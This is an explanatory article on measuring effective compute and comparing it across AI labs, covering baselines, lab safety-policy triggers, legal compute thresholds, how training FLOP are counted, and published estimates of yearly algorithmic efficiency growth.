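# Comparing effective compute across AI labs with different algorithmic baselines

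## What effective compute measures and why labs are compared on it

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used its computers. It is the amount of computation that an older, less efficient training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. Researchers use it to track progress in AI over time, and two large developers have used it to decide when a model needed new safety tests. Companies report it in different units because each measures its gains against its own earlier methods. Without that difference, effective compute would seem the natural quantity for comparing them.

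A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts those numbers to improve its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Large training runs now take more than 10^25 FLOP. The physical compute of a run is the number of operations the developer actually performed.

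If a developer trains the same kind of model several times with more compute each time, performance improves in a fairly regular way, and plotting it against compute gives a scaling curve. Each curve belongs to a particular recipe, meaning everything besides the amount of compute that determines the model's performance: the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the method for adjusting the model's parameters) and the training procedure. A better recipe reaches the same performance with less compute, so its curve lies to the left of the old one.

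Comparing models by physical compute alone can miss large differences in capability. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

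### The definition

Let C_r(p) stand for the compute that recipe r needs to reach performance p. Take a new recipe a and an earlier recipe b, which serves as the algorithmic baseline. The efficiency multiplier of a over b, at performance p, is

C_b(p) / C_a(p)

and the effective compute of a run is its physical compute times this multiplier. Suppose a run with recipe a ended at performance p. Its physical compute was C_a(p), so the multiplication leaves C_b(p). Effective compute is therefore what the baseline recipe would have had to spend to get an equally good model. Both b and p are part of the definition, and a change in either one changes the answer.

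A hypothetical lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and measures its error on text kept out of the training data. According to the lab's scaling curve for last year's recipe, that recipe would have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the same error. The multiplier is therefore 4, and the run's effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP relative to last year's recipe. The lab's recipe from two years ago would have needed 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so relative to that baseline the multiplier is 12 and the effective compute is 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The effective compute figure triples even though the model is the same, so it means little without a named baseline.

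The performance level also matters because the multiplier can change with the size of the run. A lab wouldn't normally train last year's recipe at 2 × 10^26 FLOP just to measure its performance, since the test would take four times as much compute as the new model. Instead, it runs both recipes at small scale and extrapolates the curves. If the curves are parallel (with compute on a logarithmic axis), the multiplier is the same at every scale, so the one measured in small runs also applies to the full run. If the new recipe's curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with the size of the run. If the lab had measured a multiplier of 2.5 in the small runs and applied it to the full run, it would have reported 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^26, understating its effective compute by more than a third.

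Real recipes sometimes behave this way. The Epoch AI essay cites an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with an older architecture, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. These are tiny runs, and the essay's author objects that the paper extrapolates its curves across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of frontier models. But even within the range tested, the multiplier depends on the level of performance at which the recipes are compared. Techniques whose gain changes with the size of the run are called scale-dependent innovations.

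### Safety triggers in company policies

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) committed the company to testing models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months regardless. The policy loosely defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without any improvement in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, which the company would track with something like test-set error. Effective compute suited this purpose better than physical compute because a lab that finds a better training method can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a trigger based on operations would miss the improvement.

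Besides setting the fourfold trigger, Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the capability that worried the company. A model that had just passed one round of tests could then grow fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below that capability. For higher levels of risk, Anthropic thought it might shorten the interval to 2x. The sixfold buffer works only if somebody knows where on the scaling curve a dangerous capability will appear. In the October 2024 entry of its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It dropped the buffer and kept the fourfold trigger.

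Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined effective compute more precisely. Under this definition, a pretrained model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets, including coding and science, and called the method an open research question. The measure excluded gains from fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic had no metric for those gains, so it counted them in calendar time, and six months' worth was enough to require a new assessment.

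The trigger compared each new model with the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, so the baseline moved forward with every full assessment. A moving baseline does no harm inside one company, because Anthropic needed only a ratio between two of its own models and others didn't need to be able to interpret the unit.

The same policy also used effective compute in a capability threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put average growth at about 35x a year, the product of 4.2x from larger training runs, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after pretraining. Two such years make a factor of roughly 1,000. Anthropic called the 3x an "informal estimate", and any error in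 it is squared over two years. If the true factor were 2x, the threshold would fall to about 550. Because the threshold referred to the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, Anthropic might have needed a figure for a competitor's effective compute to apply it.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, the fourfold trigger appears only in the changelog. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. The threshold for accelerated research now depends on whether progress in AI's aggregate capabilities has doubled its pace. The policy illustrates this with effective compute. If a normal year brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, a 9x "effective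 scaleup", then a year at double the pace would bring about 81x.

OpenAI chose a shorter interval in its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), promising to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The version that replaced it in April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has a different emphasis. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and Safeguards Reports, which set out the protections around it.

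### METR's definition

The most careful public definition of effective compute comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asked 8 experts and 10 forecasters with strong track records how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, and measured progress in effective compute. The study defines the scale-up between an earlier, weaker model and a later, stronger one. It is the factor by which compute would have had to rise to match the stronger model with the algorithms available when developers built the weaker one, "if a team had ~3 months to make adaptations" to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same result, the scale-up is 4x.

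The three months give engineers time to retune the baseline, since a recipe tuned for a small run tends to do badly at a hundred times the size. Without that time, the baseline would look worse than it is, and the multiplier would come out too high. How much adaptation to allow is still a choice, and a team with a year would presumably get more out of the old algorithms than a team with three months.

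METR found "the same performance" harder to define. Earlier studies had mostly used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity misses what reasoning models gain from training after pretraining, and no single benchmark faithfully compares models that are very far apart. METR therefore imagined a panel of experts who would judge the relative economic value of the two models, using benchmarks and whatever else they found useful. This definition is sound, but nobody can compute a number from it. The median expert gave the threefold speed-up by 2029 a 20% chance, and the median forecaster gave it 8%. METR saw signs that some participants had still understood the concepts differently.

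The variable p has had at least three meanings: error on a test set, a weighted mix of coding and science data, and the opinion of a hypothetical panel. Two labs could agree on a baseline and still report different multipliers because they chose different tests.

### Why one lab's figure is not enough

Some commitments in Anthropic's current policy depend on whether it is ahead of its competitors, so unlike internal safety triggers, they require knowledge of other companies. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will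 not have enough information to tell whether these conditions are met.

Anyone can compare the capabilities of models already on the market by running the same tests on them. This is harder for models that a competitor is still training or uses only internally. Effective compute is useful in these cases because an analyst can estimate from a lab's chips and training recipe how strong a model the lab could train next, before there is any model to test.

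Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation that would include measures to control the pace of development, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei put leading US companies often only a few months apart, and US and Chinese models six to twelve months apart. If effective compute grows 35x a year, as Anthropic estimated it did from 2018 to 2024, a three-month lead is a factor of about 2.4 and a six-month lead is a factor of about 6. Slower growth would make these factors smaller. A comparison that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction therefore cannot show which of two American labs is ahead if they are three months apart.

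### Laws that count operations

Legislators have also wanted to single out the most capable models, and they use physical compute to do it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider takes on extra duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists company policies like Anthropic's among the foundations of both laws, which adopted much of the policies' approach but not effective compute.

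Lawmakers had practical reasons for counting raw compute. According to the preamble to the EU Act, developers have to allocate compute before training, so they can know before the run ends whether a model will cross the line. No one can know effective compute that early, because it depends on how good the finished model is. A statute that counted effective compute would also have to name a baseline. The invented lab above, with its 5 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the European line and under the Californian one. If California counted effective compute, the lab would be over the line when measured against last year's recipe, but under it if the lab could choose its newest recipe as the baseline and report a multiplier of 1.

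A fixed threshold on the simpler measure becomes less meaningful as recipes improve, since each year a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. The drafters of the EU Act foresaw this and gave the European Commission the power to amend the threshold in light of algorithmic improvements, in effect an occasional manual correction for efficiency. Between corrections, the presumption rests only on the operation count, which outsiders often do not know, according to the Epoch AI essay.

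## Counting the physical training compute of each lab

Comparing two labs starts with counting the operations each one used for training. Developers and regulators disagree about which operations belong in that count. The choice hardly matters for a lab that measures only itself, as long as it is consistent. The hypothetical lab above used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that last year's recipe would have needed 2 × 10^26 to match. If the lab adopts a narrower rule and counts only 3.2 × 10^25, its multiplier rises from 4 to 6.25 and the product of the count and the multiplier is still 2 × 10^26, provided the narrower rule doesn't also change the count for last year's recipe.

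Combining a count made under one rule with a multiplier measured under another gives the wrong result. For example, multiplying 3.2 × 10^25 by 4 gives 1.28 × 10^26, while multiplying 5 × 10^25 by 6.25 gives about 3.1 × 10^26. These results differ by a factor of 2.4, equivalent to a three-month lead at Anthropic's estimated growth rate.

### What belongs in the count

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers checking whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, published its view in a much shorter *Issue Brief* (2024). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters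 or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Everyone counts pretraining, the long phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining used to account for nearly all training compute. Erben and colleagues guess that supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. That is about 1% of the model's pretraining compute, so it makes little difference whether a lab includes fine-tuning.

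Reinforcement learning can take much more compute. In this phase the model makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces whatever earned a good score. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 on training after pretraining. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and only about 10^11 training on it. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of that compute. The compute used to generate attempts counts toward the total under the Commission's general rule and under the test that Erben and colleagues propose. The Forum doesn't address it.

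Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. The European Commission counts the compute spent generating it, including samples the developer discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating text takes about a third as many operations as training on the same text with a model of the same size. Generation in this example therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training on the 10 selected samples, and including it raises the total for that data by a factor of 4.3. A lab that downloaded equivalent data would count none of the generation compute. Erben and colleagues would leave out the generation of any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because human-written text can be reused in the same way. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic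 data generation among the activities that count.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. If the student took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the teacher 10^26, including the teacher would raise the total by a factor of 21. There is a good argument for leaving it out, since one teacher can serve many students and, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of its compute to attribute to each. But leaving it out makes the student's recipe look extraordinarily efficient, and a rival without a teacher could not match it with the same compute. The Forum doesn't mention teachers, but it treats separately trained models as separate, which suggests leaving teachers out.

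Developers also build new models on the parameters of old ones. If a lab trains a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model for another 10^25 FLOP, the Commission counts 4 × 10^25. The Commission's rule differs from that of Erben and colleagues when a lab combines several models. If a lab merges ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one larger model, the Commission counts 10^26. Erben and colleagues count only the largest model's compute, 10^25, because they doubt that combining models adds capability in proportion to the compute. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute. The Commission uses a different test to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

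All three sets of rules leave out experiments and discarded runs. The Commission excludes them because they improve the final model only through the lessons people learn from them. The table applies the rules to the hypothetical lab, using invented amounts.

| Where the compute went | Amount (10^25 FLOP) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
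| Reinforcement learning, parameter updates | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Training the teacher model | 6.0 | No | No | Probably not |
| Experiments and discarded runs | 20.0 | No | No | No |
| Total | | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 to 5.0 |

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total. Reinforcement learning makes up 25% of the 4.0 in the table, so the lab would have to track it. If the lab had used 0.7 for it instead of 1.0, its share would have been below 20%, and the lab could have left it out and reported 3.0.

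### Compute spent on research

Experiments take up most of the money that labs spend on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' R&D compute spending with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's spending, and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, come from documents they filed before going public in January 2026.

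These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Chips sit idle more during research, when jobs fail or engineers are debugging them, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%.

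A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

It makes sense to exclude research compute when calculating effective compute. What a lab learns from experiments goes into its training recipe, and the multiplier already accounts for the recipe, so adding the experiments to physical compute would count their benefit twice. Research compute is still relevant to how quickly a lab's recipe is likely to improve.

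### Counting from the architecture or from the chips

Someone who knows a model's architecture and training data can calculate the operations directly. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. This makes six operations per parameter per token, so for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token:

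training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

When a model trains on the same data more than once, each pass counts toward its training compute. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion tokens and a total of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

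Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Llama 3.1 405B illustrates both methods. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes the extra compute needed for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

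The hardware method estimates Meta's training compute from the 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips it used, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Their combined peak is 1.62 × 10^19 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation they would need 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the number of chips would have to guess the time and the utilisation. Erben and colleagues say that large runs usually last two to four months, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, gives typical utilisation as 30% to 50%. These ranges allow anything from 2.5 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This includes the right answer, but the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, which is too wide a range to separate two close competitors.

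A lab that measures its own utilisation can be much more precise. But labs often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs and dividing by peak speed. If they then put this number into the hardware formula, they get the architecture formula back, so the two methods will agree even if the estimate is wrong. Comparing the methods is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the chips' own logs.

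Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough detail and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission lets developers choose any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, so two labs that used the same amount of compute could report totals that differ by a factor of 1.86 and both comply. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts both methods, and allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The Forum and the Commission both leave out recomputation, in which developers calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory.

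### Why equal counts can mean different things

Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A lab that trains in 8-bit arithmetic therefore reports 1.5 times as much compute as a lab that trains in 16-bit arithmetic on the same chips, for the same time and at the same utilisation.

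The Commission, the Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues defend this on the grounds that, at equal operation counts, models trained in 32-bit arithmetic perform only marginally better than those trained in 16-bit. That argument is reasonable for the formats in common use but offers little support for treating more extreme ones the same way. In BitNet, an experimental design, most of the arithmetic uses single-bit weights. For such models, Erben and colleagues suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, a figure they derived from the energy the operations consume. Counting all operations equally would leave it at about 6, or 38 times as much.

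A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only some of them for each token, so its training compute depends on the parameters it uses, not the total. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter used per token, its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting all the parameters would overstate it twentyfold. A dense model with 50 billion parameters would need the same compute to train on the same data, but it would probably be weaker, since developers use sparsity to get the same capability for less compute. A comparison of effective compute should include this advantage in the algorithmic multiplier.

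Labs with the same total compute can also divide it differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training and pretraining yield different amounts of capability per operation. Two labs that both report 4 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have gained quite different amounts of capability from it.

### What outsiders know

When developers don't publish their training compute, Epoch AI estimates it. It prefers to count operations from the model's architecture, because estimating from hardware and training time usually requires a guess about utilisation. When a source counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, Epoch AI doubles the figure to match how chip makers report speed. It generally records fine-tuning compute separately.

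Epoch AI labels its estimates for each model "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value should fall within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, 90% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 is labeled speculative because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about chips and training time. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so some compute estimates are more certain than their labels suggest.

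The uncertainty grows when an analyst divides one lab's estimate by another's. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the ratio of two "confident" estimates is uncertain by a factor of nearly 5 in either direction, and the ratio of two "likely" ones by a factor of about 26. Errors that affect both labs equally cancel out, such as overestimating utilisation by the same factor for both.

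The hardware method is even less reliable for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same number of chip-hours could therefore mean twenty times as many operations at 20% utilisation as at 1%.

Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores when it knows little about a model's hardware or architecture. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses it to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. The result is closer to effective compute than to physical compute, because the method assumes the model's lab is about as efficient as the labs on the curve. Multiplying the estimate by an efficiency gain would count the same advantage twice. Epoch AI advises against using these estimates to study how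 compute relates to benchmark scores.

It can be hard to tell from outside even whether a lab's training compute rose or fell between models. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

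Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate yet of its training compute that is precise enough to test that forecast. There also seem to be no public estimates that precise for comparable closed models from 2026.

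## Estimating yearly efficiency growth from published models

Outsiders cannot measure a lab's efficiency multiplier without its recipes. But researchers have used more than a decade of published models, many with a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute, to estimate how fast efficiency improves each year across the industry. An analyst needs this rate when one lab measures its gains against a 2024 recipe and a rival uses one from 2025, because the older baseline adds roughly an extra year of progress to the first lab's multiplier.

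Published estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 1.7x to about 60x. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in growth, since the oldest study covers image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and the newest cover language models up to 2025. But one team obtained estimates from 2.7x to 20x from a single dataset by changing its method.

Many researchers report a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to fall by half. A halving time of h months converts to a yearly factor like this:

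yearly factor = 2^(12 / h)

A halving time of 8 months corresponds to efficiency growth of about 2.8x a year, 16 months to 1.7x, 22 months to 1.5x, and 2 months to 64x. An interval of 2 to 22 months around a central estimate of 8 therefore becomes 1.5x to 64x around 2.8x. Nearly all of that range is on the fast side, although the interval in months extends further on the slow side.

### The compute needed to match an old model

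The simplest method is to measure how much compute later training recipes need to match an old model's performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this with AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. It re-implemented 15 popular open-source classifiers, with few adjustments, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44x less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 11x over the same period.

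This method needs no theory of how performance depends on compute, and every data point is a real training run. The result still depends on how well the old model's developers used their compute. If they had trained AlexNet for only 62 passes through the data, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x instead of 44x from the same later models.

The result also depends on the performance level. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates halving times for five levels of ImageNet accuracy, the share of photographs a model labels correctly on its first guess. The yearly factors in the last column follow from the formula above.

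| Accuracy required | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000x |

An early recipe can reach an easy threshold with only a little more compute than later recipes, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. The multiplier is C_b(p) / C_a(p), and C_b(p) grows without limit as the performance p approaches the best that the old recipe b can do at any size. The top models of the time reached about 87% without extra training data, so the last row mainly shows that old recipes could barely reach 88% at all, and it shouldn't be read as a rate of algorithmic progress.

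The threshold does not explain the whole difference, though. AlexNet's own accuracy was about 63%, and for thresholds on either side of that, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times are under 8 months, half of what Hernandez and Brown found. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that re-implemented old models benefit from modern software libraries, which would hide some of the progress. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because a faster library does the same operations in less time and both studies count operations. The choice of models may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu used more than a hundred models as their developers published them, and left out re-implementations because they considered the reported results unreliable.

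### Fitting one equation to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu's own solution was to drop the threshold and fit a single equation to all the models at once, with separate terms for compute, data and the year of publication. They found a halving time of about 9 months for image classifiers, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, extended the approach to language models. Their starting point is a known scaling law:

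L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error when it predicts the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other two terms are the errors caused by too small a model and too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the recipe and the test.

Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as extra parameters and extra data. A model published in year Y behaves like a model from a reference year Y0 with these larger quantities:

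N_eff = N × exp(α′ (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(β′ (Y − Y0))

They put N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D. Fitting the law to models of many sizes and dates then yields the growth rates α′ and β′ that best explain why later models predict text better than earlier models of the same size. Effective parameters double every T_N = ln 2 / α′ years, and effective data every T_D = ln 2 / β′ years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the formula from the previous section, so the two growth rates add up:

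1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

T_C is the doubling time of effective compute, or equivalently the halving time of the compute needed. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 7.5 months.

Ho and colleagues collected data from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Each model had a score on at least one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Of more than 400 models, 231 had a known date, size and amount of training data. The researchers used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 of the 231. They then compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. The variant they preferred explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out scores.

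"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. The confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months in the abstract of the March 2024 preprint, and 2 to 22 months in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year.

The narrower interval comes from the preferred variant alone, which had a median of 8.4 months and a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. It covers only the uncertainty in the fitted numbers, assuming the form of the equation is right. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues pooled the estimates from all the forms they plotted, which gave a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. This wider interval also includes uncertainty about which equation to use. The preprint had already pooled its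 ten best variants, with a median of 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6, but its abstract didn't mention those figures.

Two other changes make the versions harder to compare. The preferred variant's own median doubling time fell from 8.4 months to 6.1 (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), which raises its yearly factor from 2.7x to 3.9x. The conference paper also labels the pooled interval as 90% in the abstract and 95% in the main text.

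The preprint's interval corresponds to efficiency growth of 1.8x to 6.3x a year, and the conference abstract's to 1.5x to 64x. Rounding matters at the fast end, because a halving time of 1.7 months gives 133x a year, about twice the 64x for 2 months. The wider interval is better to quote, since nobody knows which equation is right, but its upper end is not believable. At a halving time of 2 months, the compute needed for a given performance would have fallen by a factor of about 10^16 between 2014 and 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues saw no gain as large as 10^4 in their data. They were sceptical of the fastest estimates and included them for transparency.

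Over the same nine years, the central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000x from better algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against relying on the 22,000x figure, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* challenges it, arguing that efficiency gains depend on the size of the run. If the halving time were 22 months, the gain would be only about 30x.

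Later models in the dataset tend to be both larger and better designed, so the two effects are hard to separate with the equation. The equation also counts gains from better training data as algorithmic gains, so a lab comparison that later adjusts separately for data quality will count them twice.

The study's largest limitation for present use is that its data ends in 2023. It also measures only how well models predict ordinary text after pretraining. Epoch AI notes in its summary that the study leaves out gains from later stages of training, which have since become a large part of labs' work. The 8-month figure describes pretraining up to 2023 well, but there is little reason to treat it as the current rate.

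### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers who want to include newer models have to replace the old text collections with harder tests, and those tests don't last long. Models often reach the top of a new benchmark within a year or two, and weak models score nothing on it, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and tests on one scale. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. Their equation resembles the ones that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

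score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, but for scale, GPT-4, as released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

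The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability a recipe gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. (This b has nothing to do with the benchmark label in the previous equation.) A better recipe has a higher b and reaches the same capability with less compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, then

yearly factor = exp(Δb / k)

Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Calculated with this value, b rose by 0.297 a year across models that set new capability records, excluding those known to be distilled. This gives efficiency growth of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year.

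The estimates range from 1x to 50x a year. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which enters the calculation twice. A smaller k means that extra compute explains less of the observed improvement, so more of it is attributed to better recipes and Δb goes up. The formula then divides this larger Δb by the smaller k and uses the result as an exponent. The central estimate is 4x a year with LLaMA 2's k of 0.20, and 20x with LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it.

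All three families come from Meta, so using the 6x to compare other labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, assumes that their models gain as much from extra compute as Meta's do.

The researchers also tried other methods on their data:

- Counting only the models with the best recipes for their time, instead of the most capable models, gave 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.
- Including distilled models, which added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, gave 5x.
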